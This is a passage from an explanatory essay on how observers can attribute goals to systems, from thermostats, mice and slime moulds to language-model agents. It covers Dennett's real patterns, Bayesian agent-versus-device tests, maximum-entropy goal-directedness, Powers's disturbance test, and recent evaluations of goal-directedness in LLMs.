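This is a reason to treat the products of selection as agents, but not selection itself. In the earlier example, tall trees take over a forest of short ones, and every tree ends up with fewer seedlings. Someone who thinks that selection aims at high average fitness would predict that the forest stays short. The rule that variants with more offspring become more common correctly predicts that tall trees take over, without mentioning a goal.

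### Real patterns

A description can be useful even if it is false. Sailors navigated well by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turned round the Earth. So the success of the intentional stance might not show that a system really has a goal.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied that a description which predicts well must be tracking some pattern, and he gave a test for whether a pattern is real. He printed 900-dot pictures of five black bars separated by white, then had a computer change some of the dots at random. Sending an exact copy of a picture by listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and list the exceptions, which takes only about 70 bits if 9 dots are wrong and about 725 if 225 are wrong. If half are wrong, it takes nearly 900, and describing the bars no longer shortens the message.

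By Dennett's test, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. People with different eyes or interests may notice different patterns in the same data. But they can't make a pattern real by wanting it to be there, because a description that fits badly has to list its exceptions, and those make it longer.

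Two observers can also use different patterns and both be right. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer errors. Brown wins a larger share of his bets, but Jones calculates faster and can place more of them. Both get rich, and nothing in the dots makes one pattern the correct one.

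His most striking example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. Engineers have shown that one could build a computer out of patterns on this grid, so one could also build a chess player, using about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to every cell at each step, since no parts are hidden. An observer who realised it was playing chess could instead look for White's best move, and would usually predict correctly after a few seconds' thought.

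The chess player consists only of cells that follow the rule, but an observer who doesn't see the chess is missing something. Dennett called his position "mild realism". It lies between the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain and the view that the pattern exists only in the observer's mind.

Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and that of a ring is in the empty space in the middle. He then defined the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but it doesn't help anyone predict anything. An observer can define whatever goals she likes, but most of them will be just as useless for prediction.

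### Agents and devices

A goal is more useful for explaining a system when it accounts for many different behaviors. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett accepts that one can explain a thermostat by what it wants and perceives. But he contrasts it with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These movements all get food, but a physiologist who described each one separately would find nothing that they share and other movements lack. A thermostat only closes a switch when the room is cold, so it has no variety of behaviors for a goal to unify.

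Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. A device description specifies what the system does in response to each input, as a table would. An agent description names something that the system optimises, and leaves the observer to work out which action serves it best. If the observer starts with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

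Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or many possible devices, and the observer decides how much weight to give each one.

Orseau and colleagues say that a falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, heat" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 °C". One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe by its goal. It only reacts to the position on the board and doesn't search ahead, but a list of its reactions would be enormous, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes six words.

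### Ten forks

For example, an object might travel along a path with ten two-way forks and take the turn towards a pond at each one. The observer has eight possible goals in mind, including the pond, and considers them equally likely.

Suppose first that the object is a device with "left" or "right" written in a table beside each fork. If all tables are equally likely, the chance that a table produces these ten turns is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Now suppose that it is an agent that never makes mistakes. The chance that its goal is the pond is 1/8, and then all ten turns follow. If the other seven goals would each have required a different turn somewhere, the chance of this behaviour is 1/8. So the odds are

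$$\frac{1/8}{1/1{,}024} = 128$$

to 1 in favour of an agent. After three forks they would have been even, because picking one goal out of eight takes as much information as listing three turns. Every further fork doubles them. An observer who initially thought an agent a thousand times less likely than a device would still favour the device after ten forks, by about 8 to 1.

However, the way to the pond turns out to be left at every fork, so a very simple device that always turns left also fits. Suppose the observer gives a quarter of the weight for devices to "always turn left", a quarter to "always turn right" and half to the random tables. The chance that a device produces ten left turns is then slightly over 1/4, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a device.

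The object did the same thing in both calculations, and only the list of alternatives changed. If the observer had given "always turn left" just 1% of the weight for devices and the rest to the tables, the agent would still have been ahead by about 11 to 1. The verdict changes when that rule gets about 12% of the weight, and no fact about the object determines whether it should get that much.

If the pond is on the right at an eleventh fork and the object turns right, this rules out "always turn left", and even the observer who gave it a quarter of the weight favours an agent by 512 to 1. Observers who start with different weights can therefore come to agree, provided they see the object somewhere their descriptions predict different behaviour.

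### A triangle in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the full method on a triangle that moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices chose each move according to what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. This gave 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were about 280 trillion possible tables matching situations to moves. Each agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. Both devices and agents could make mistakes. The experimenters steered the triangle, so they were testing the method on how its path looked, not on what was inside it.

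| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that it could have reached in 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
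| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These verdicts mostly match what a person would say. But the odds favor an agent much more strongly for the clumsy journey than for the perfect one, because the clumsy journey was longer and its target was harder to reach. The odds therefore measure how sure an observer should be that the triangle has a goal, but they are a poor measure of how strongly it pursues that goal.

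The triangle that switched goals was classed as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed for agents that do so. When they considered only agents with one fixed goal, the same path favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. The random path was classed as a device's only because the agents predicted it even worse than the devices did. Assuming four equally likely moves at every step would have predicted it about 20 times better than the devices did.

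### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The paper's measure is how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

This requires a prediction of how something with that goal would behave, including something that isn't very good at reaching it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves that level. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. By choosing the most random behaviour, the observer assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. The score is

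$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \text{average of}\ \left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\beta(a)$ is the predicted probability of the action the system actually takes, $n$ is the number of actions available, and $\beta$ sets how competent the supposed agent is. The observer uses whichever $\beta$ gives the best predictions.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one with cheese on it, and moves left or right. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

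| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the avoider's score negative. Multiplying the value of the cheese by ten doesn't change the score, which is sensible because the observer's choice of units shouldn't matter.

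They tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. When they made its choices more random, the score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even the best possible behaviour scored lower, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. But the score stayed high if the observer could choose whichever goal best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

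In the fork example, an object that goes towards the pond ten times out of ten scores ln 1,024, or about 6.9. It gets this score even if every turn was to the left, because MEG compares the goal's predictions only with random guessing, and not with a simple rule such as "always turn left" that would predict just as well. By this measure, the thermostat is as goal-directed as anything else that makes the same number of two-way choices without a mistake. An observer can use MEG to show that behaviour isn't random, but must also rule out the simple rules before calling it goal-directed.

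The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always responds the same way gets the highest score if its goal can be to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding the system's own actions from the possible goals. An observer can also miss a goal by not measuring the right thing, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the system has none.

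### The mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If we take a mouse looking for cheese and remove the cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good as the most careful search. The same is true if a stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

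MacDermott and colleagues had proved that MEG is zero whenever a system can't affect the supposed goal, so all these cases score zero. That score is right for the stone, but it seems wrong for a mouse that sniffs its way along every wall of an empty maze, because a mouse asleep in the corner also scores zero. Richard Taylor raised this problem in 1950 with the example of a man who searches for a ring that has gone down the drain. The man's behaviour is a search because of where he thinks the ring might be, but his MEG score depends on what he can actually achieve.

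Their other main objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, or any cheddar, or any cheese, or anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. An experimenter can test between any two of these goals, for instance by offering brie to see whether the mouse wants only cheddar, but some other detail of the goal will always remain undecided.

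I think this shows less than Rajcic and Søgaard conclude. If the mouse has never encountered buffalo cheese, there may be no fact about whether it wants some, but there can still be a fact that it is after food and not trying to escape. People's goals are indefinite in the same way. A woman who goes out for bread may not have decided which loaf to buy, but she is still shopping. The objection does count against any method that always picks the best-fitting goal without penalizing extra detail. In the windy grid, such a method assigned an agent with a wide target the narrower goal of reaching only the nearest squares.

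Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that real animals react to one another. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the second mouse is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The second mouse may be making the same kind of judgement about the first. The calculations soon become impossible. They ask whether this means the goal is absent or the model is inadequate. An inadequate model seems more likely, since nobody can calculate the weather exactly either.

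### A goal for everything

An observer who is free to invent both a system's goals and its beliefs can make any system look rational. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study "as-if" agency. They ask when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether real agency requires something more.

Their observer attributes to the system a goal and a picture of its surroundings, then checks whether its actions would give it the best chance of reaching the goal if the picture were accurate. Because the picture can be wrong, this approach can handle the mouse without cheese. The observer can attribute to the mouse a picture that includes cheese, and the mouse's search is sensible given that picture.

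But every system passes, even one that always responds in the same way, because the observer can say it believes any other response would permanently ruin its chances of reaching its goal. A stone, for example, lies still because it believes that moving would ruin its chances. A system that behaves randomly also passes if the observer gives it a goal that its actions can't affect. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem". In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say it calls into question whether agents can be told from non-agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do.

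The fork example suggests that the theorem is less damaging than it sounds. An observer could explain the ten turns by saying that the object thinks it must turn left, then right, then right again, and so on. There are 1,024 such goals, one for each sequence of turns. If they are equally likely, the chance of picking the correct one is 1/1,024, the same as for the random table. Such a goal only restates the table, so the observer gains nothing by using it. "It wants to reach the pond" does 128 times better. The theorem shows that any behaviour is consistent with having a goal, but not how much a particular goal explains. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't yet determine which attributions are better.

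They also warn against treating mechanical and goal-based descriptions as rivals, because both can be true of the same system. The example of the forks supports this. Suppose that, of the weight the observer gives to devices, a thousandth goes to machines that work out the route to one of the eight places and follow it. The odds in favour of an agent then rise with each fork but level off near 1,000 to 1, because the hypothesis of a machine that works out the route to the pond predicts every turn as well as the hypothesis of an agent that wants to get there. By then the observer knows that the object steers towards the pond, but watching it at more forks won't help decide whether to call it an agent or a device with a route planner.

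Even when a goal is clear, behaviour may not reveal the beliefs behind it. Suppose a man on a raft fires a flare and can't tell whether anyone saw it. If someone did, he will be rescued whatever he does next, so his next decision matters only if nobody did. He should therefore act as though the flare failed, even if he is 90% sure it worked. McGregor and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that need to succeed only once. An observer who goes by the man's actions can consistently attribute to him the belief that the flare failed, though he would deny believing it.

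### Looking inside

Examining the system's internal states might settle such cases. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a way to do this. (A POMDP is a problem in which an agent has to act without seeing everything that matters.) The observer pairs each internal state with a belief. When the system receives a signal, its new state must be paired with the belief that Bayes' rule requires, and each action must be the best one given that belief and the goal.

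This rules out many explanations that would fit the behaviour alone. It still leaves more than one possible goal, because the beliefs have to be consistent with one another but don't have to be true. The test is also too strict for animals, since it requires perfect reasoning, and Biehl and Virgo don't claim that it describes living things realistically.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small artificial networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained two kinds of program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They take this as a sign that one goal can have many physical forms, so there is no common trace to find. But a network's behaviour follows entirely from its settings, so if networks trained on the two tasks behave differently, their settings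 must differ in some way that these programs failed to detect.

### Arbitrary, or relative as velocity is?

Abel and colleagues generalise these difficulties by arguing that each of the four conditions for agency depends on a choice the observer makes. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

The observer has to decide where the system ends, such as whether a man's stick is part of the system when he is holding it. She has to decide which causes to include, since that can determine whether a movement began inside the system or outside it. She also has to decide which goals count as meaningful, because one can say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Finally, she has to decide what counts as adapting, since a thermostat changes its output when the room gets colder but never changes the rule that connects temperature to output.

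Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and conclude that nobody can say whether a system has agency except relative to a frame. Their arguments are informal, and some of them show only that two reasonable frames can lead to different answers in some cases. In other cases, such as a hungry dog, every reasonable frame could still lead to the same answer.

Something can depend on a frame of reference and still be a matter of fact. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. She has no speed apart from a frame, but once someone chooses the track as the frame, anyone can measure her speed. Similarly, once an observer has listed and weighted the possible goals and devices, the odds of 128 to 1 follow, and an observer who chose different weights would have to agree that they follow.

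The earlier thermostat with the faulty sensor, which holds the room at 25 °C when set to 20 °C, shows that observers using different frames can name different goals without contradicting each other. An observer who looks only at the thermostat will say its goal is 25 °C and correctly predict that the room will return to 25 °C after someone opens a window. An observer who counts the householder as part of the system will say the goal is 20 °C and correctly predict that the householder will soon turn the dial down to 15 °C. Each can work out the other's prediction from the size of the fault.

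However, the comparison with velocity fails in two ways. First, physicists have an exact rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for converting goals. The two observers of the thermostat can convert theirs because the case is so simple. Second, Abel and colleagues leave an exact definition of a frame to future work.

The other difference is that some frames for goals are better than others, whereas the train and the track are equally good frames for describing steady motion. The choice of frame is therefore less arbitrary for goals. Someone who drew the boundary around the thermostat and the piano, and credited the pair with a goal, would have something like Dennett's lost socks. Someone who treated a hungry dog as a table of reactions would need a very long table, and would still predict the dog's behaviour less well than a neighbour who says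 that it wants its dinner.

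## How should we test a non-human system for goals?

We can test the claim that a dog wants its dinner without first deciding whether the dog has a mind. We can shut the kitchen door and see whether the dog comes round through the garden, or move the bowl to the garage and see whether the dog goes there.

If intelligence comes in degrees, we can ask the same questions about any system: which outcome it brings about, how large a disturbance it can overcome, and in how many ways it can do so. Observers who describe a system's goals differently can still agree about what it did when someone blocked its path.

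### Disturbing the suspected target

The American control theorist William T. Powers tested for the controlled variable, the quantity that a system holds near some value. The observer guesses what the quantity is and works out how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing. The guess is wrong if the quantity changes by that much, but may be right if the system's actions cancel most of the change.

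Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, tried this on people sitting at a screen. Four bars of light drifted up and down, each under its own random disturbance. One handle moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. Powers asked each person to pick a bar and hold it still. The handle's movements affected every bar equally, but three bars wandered and one hardly moved. When he covered the chosen bar with cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

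How well a system holds its target depends on the strength of its feedback loop. If $G$ is the number of millimetres of correction that a person makes for each millimetre of error, then

$$\text{remaining error} = \frac{\text{effect of the disturbance alone}}{1+G}$$

Powers estimated that $G$ was at least 30 for most practised people. A disturbance that by itself would have moved the bar 31 millimetres therefore moved it 1 millimetre or less.

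This success can mislead a researcher who looks for the stimulus behind an action. The handle's position usually had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the position of the chosen bar, because the bar hardly moved. The handle's correlation with the disturbance, which the person couldn't see, was above 0.99. A researcher using the usual statistics would therefore dismiss the bar's position as the stimulus, even though it was the only thing the person was watching.

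Testing a thermostat shows that it controls the temperature at its sensor. If someone brings in a second heater, the thermostat runs its own heater less and the room stays near 20 °C, as we would expect if it controlled the temperature of the whole room. But if someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the room gets cold. This agrees with Powers's principle that control systems control what they sense. A marble in a bowl also resists a push, but it has no sensor to cover, so it fails the last part of the test.

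Slime moulds do well on a similar test. In 2010 Audrey Dussutour and her colleagues offered them pairs of foods, one with too much protein and the other with too much carbohydrate. The slime moulds grew over both in proportions that gave them about twice as much protein as carbohydrate.

Natural selection can also pass part of the test. In the earlier example, birds raise the most young from five eggs, and selection brings the average back to five after a storm blows in birds that lay seven. The deaths of chicks act as the sensor. An experimenter could cover it by feeding all the chicks by hand, so that large broods no longer starved. The average should then rise and stay high.

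The test can find only the goals that the observer thinks to test for. In another experiment, Powers asked people to hold a different aspect of the display steady. Some kept two bars level with each other while both wandered up and down. An observer who tested each bar separately would have concluded that these people weren't controlling anything.

### Blocking the route and moving the goal

A system can pass Powers's test with a single response, so the next step is to block that response and see whether the system reaches the same result another way. A thermostat with a dead heater fails immediately. A slime mould usually gets round a barrier in front of its food, and bacteria that can no longer use one defence against an antibiotic may evolve another. An experimenter can measure this ability by degree, blocking routes one at a time and counting how many must be blocked before the system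 fails. Comparing systems this way is fair only if each system has another route physically open to it.

We can test whether a system is pursuing a goal or acting from habit by moving the goal or making it worthless. Psychologists call an action habitual if the animal keeps doing it whether or not the result is still worth having. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards. When the rats returned to the lever, those with moderate training pressed it much less than before, so they had been pressing it to get pellets. In a further experiment, Adams gave some rats about five times as much training, and these rats kept pressing.

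The lever delivered no pellets during the final test. If it had, each nasty pellet could have discouraged the next press, and the experimenters couldn't have told whether the rat had already connected the lever with the pellets. Both groups of rats made the same movement, so the experimenters could tell them apart only by changing the pellets' value.

A thermostat follows a new setting immediately but never changes its own setting. The lineage of bacteria that evolved an easily mutated site is more like the rats with long training, because it would keep producing mutants after the switching stopped.

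An experimenter could test a slime mould by moving the sugar to a place the organism had already crossed. Its habit of avoiding its own slime would then steer it away from the sugar. It would reach the sugar only if the sugar were a stronger signal than the slime.

### Looking for a stored target

A thermostat's dial is an ideal example of a stored target. Someone can find it, read it, turn it from 20 °C to 17 °C and watch the room cool to the new setting. Turning it is the important step, because a thermometer on the wall would also read about 20 °C at first, but moving its needle wouldn't change the temperature at which the room settles.

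There are good reasons to look inside a system as well as watch what it does. One is that results can mislead. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the best poker player at a table, who can still lose because of bad cards. The paper proposes three classes of system: those that only react, those that also have a memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change as a result of what they do. It considers the third class necessary for agency, but not sufficient.

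Ashby's homeostat seems to belong in the third class, since its own swings change its connections. The thermostat is harder to place because Kagan and colleagues list the classic on/off thermostat in the first class but a "bang-bang" thermostat, which also just switches on and off, in the second. Perhaps the difference is whether the device keeps its last position, on or off, when the temperature is between its two switching points. If so, even classifying a device by its internal workings depends on how closely someone describes it.

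Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness inside neural networks. They reasoned that a system that does well when rewards are rare must look further ahead than one rewarded at every step. To imitate this difference, they further trained copies of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems. They corrected some copies on every piece of each answer, and others on only one piece chosen at random.

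A second program learned to use the copies' internal activity to tell the two kinds apart. It still could when the copies had trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies with ten corrections per answer between the two. Xu and Rivera call this preliminary evidence. The result shows that the training left a recognisable trace, but a model that received fewer corrections doesn't obviously have more of a goal. The method also doesn't identify a target, so nobody could use it the way they use the dial.

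A system might have a goal without storing a complete record of it. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow. They also cite recordings by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues of mouse brain cells that tracked the animal's progress through a task. An animal could use such a record of progress with several different goals. A search for a stored picture of the cheese would then find nothing, even though the mouse reliably reached the cheese.

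### Can a language model do better than it does?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. When it fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score is

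$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of ability} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block would typically be wrong by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2. If a model compared that block with an 8.5-centimetre one, it would pick the wrong block as taller about a third of the time with one reading of each, and about 4% of the time with 16.

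The researchers first tested how well a model could measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors to simulate the towers it should have been able to build. Suppose random pairs of blocks make towers averaging 15 centimetres. A model that could reach 16.8 centimetres but averages 16.2 scores 0.67, because it gains 1.2 of a possible 1.8 centimetres over random pairs. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16 centimetres scores 1 if it averages 16, although its towers are shorter.

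Most models didn't use their full ability. All of them took fewer readings when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after one reading. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, but these were models available in early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

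The score is reliable only if the model performs as well as it can in the simple measuring task. Otherwise, the researchers underestimate its ability and the score comes out too high. A low score is also hard to interpret, because training may have taught the model to keep its answers short. The model would then be putting another goal ahead of building the tower, much as a person might save effort. Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only the pursuit of goals given in the instructions.

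They also tested persistence by making a tower fall and seeing whether the model rebuilt it. Psychologists test persistence in people by giving them letters that can't form a word and timing how long they keep trying. Such a test can detect the pursuit of something that doesn't exist, like the ring that has gone down the drain.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the tests of blocking and moving. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in grids with walls, with the whole grid visible at every step. It made more mistakes in larger grids and among more walls. Rotating the grid or exchanging the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just repeating a fixed route. But the researchers moved the goal only between runs,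 not while the model was on its way.

When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched a key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour resembles that of the rats that kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted.

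The researchers also reconstructed a rough map of each grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on this map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a faulty picture of where things were. This evidence is weaker than the 58% suggests, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily fit a wrong map by luck. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall (about 87% of them, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed map). In preliminary tests, changing the activity in one layer didn't change the moves, but changing all the layers together sometimes did, so the researchers haven't yet found a simple way to control them.

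### What would change its behaviour?

Levin suggests ranking systems by the simplest effective way to change their behavior, and calls this scale persuadability. Methods lower in the table require less knowledge of the system's parts and let the system do more of the work.

| Method | What a person has to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire it | How the relevant parts work | A mechanical clock |
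| Reset its target | Where the target is and how to change it | A thermostat |
| Train it | What it seeks and avoids | A pigeon |
| Give it a reason | What it believes and cares about | A person |

For example, people have trained pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Nobody could do this by controlling the pigeon's nerve cells one by one. At the other extreme, nobody says a vacuum flask knows whether to keep soup hot or lemonade cold, because crediting it with knowledge wouldn't help anyone make a better flask.

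A slime mould can get used to crossing a bridge coated with a bitter substance, so it responds to a simple kind of training. A lineage also responds to training, if we count choosing which members reproduce, as breeders do. Levin thinks some networks of genes might too, since models of them can learn to associate one stimulus with another. If real networks do the same, doctors might be able to change how they behave with a series of drug doses instead of altering the genes.

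Words change what a language model does, but that doesn't show that it responds to reasons as a person can. A voice-controlled lamp also responds to words, and an instruction like "really go for it" gives no reason. A better test would give the model a good argument and an equally long bad one for the same action. If both worked equally well, the model would be responding to the request rather than the argument.

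Particular behaviours are easier to place on the scale than whole systems. Changing how a man walks may take surgery, while a friend can change how he votes by talking to him. A system's place also depends on what people have learned to do with it, so someone who doesn't know how to train pigeons will rank them too low.

### Too many minds or too few

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a terrier called Tony that could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had seen the dog push its head between the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch, and then get quicker over several weeks. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. He later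 added that the rule doesn't exclude the higher ability if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

Levin argues that the canon doesn't make explanations simpler, and that scientists who are afraid to attribute goals miss useful ways of controlling a system. The primatologist Frans de Waal similarly criticized the refusal to see human traits in animals, which he called "anthropodenial". If a chimpanzee and a person behave alike in the same situation, supposing that their reasons differ may require an extra change in their evolution. A simpler account of the animal's mind can therefore require a more complicated account of its history. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has proposed dropping the canon and accepting whichever explanation the evidence supports.

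How cautious we should be depends partly on how common the ability is. Suppose a test detects 90% of the systems that have it and wrongly picks out 10% of those that don't. If only 10 systems in 1,000 have the ability, the test correctly picks out 9 and wrongly picks out 99, so about 8% of positive results are correct. If 500 have it, 90% of positive results are correct. Morgan's caution is therefore better suited to a survey of household appliances, where the ability is probably rarer, than to a study of apes.

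Levin goes further and says there is no such thing as anthropomorphism, because humans have no essential property that other agents lack completely. But someone can still greatly overestimate an ability that a system has only to a small degree, for example by expecting a thermostat to notice that the house is empty.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, name the two errors we can make about artificial systems. "Artificial Mind Blindness" is failing to recognise psychological organisation because a system isn't biological, and "Artificial Mind Projection" is inferring a human-like mind from fluent behaviour. They note that a language model can write "I may be wrong" and still be badly mistaken about how reliable its answers are. Comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right is a better test of whether it can judge its own reliability than whether it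 uses such phrases.

### From goals to moral standing

A system can pass all these tests without giving good evidence that it feels anything. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to objects they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. William James's headless frog used its spinal cord to wipe acid off its leg, and few people think a spinal cord suffers.

Researchers who study pain in animals therefore look for more than successful avoidance. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave shells of a kind they liked less, so they seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell. This trade-off is harder to explain as a reflex. But an engineer could program a robot to make the same trade-off, and most people wouldn't take that as proof that the robot was in pain.

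Philosophers disagree about whether a system's goals matter morally if it can't feel anything. Peter Singer holds that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism, conscious or not, has a good of its own, because its activity is directed towards its survival and reproduction. He didn't extend this to ordinary machines, whose goals come from the people who make them. More recently, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that some artificial agents may have desires, and that things can go well or badly for them even if they aren't conscious.

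Kagan and colleagues point out that describing two systems in the same terms doesn't make them morally equal. Singer would say that a researcher who traps a slime mould behind a barrier does it no wrong unless it can feel. Taylor would want the researcher to have a good reason for harming the mould, but wouldn't ask for one from someone who unplugs a thermostat.
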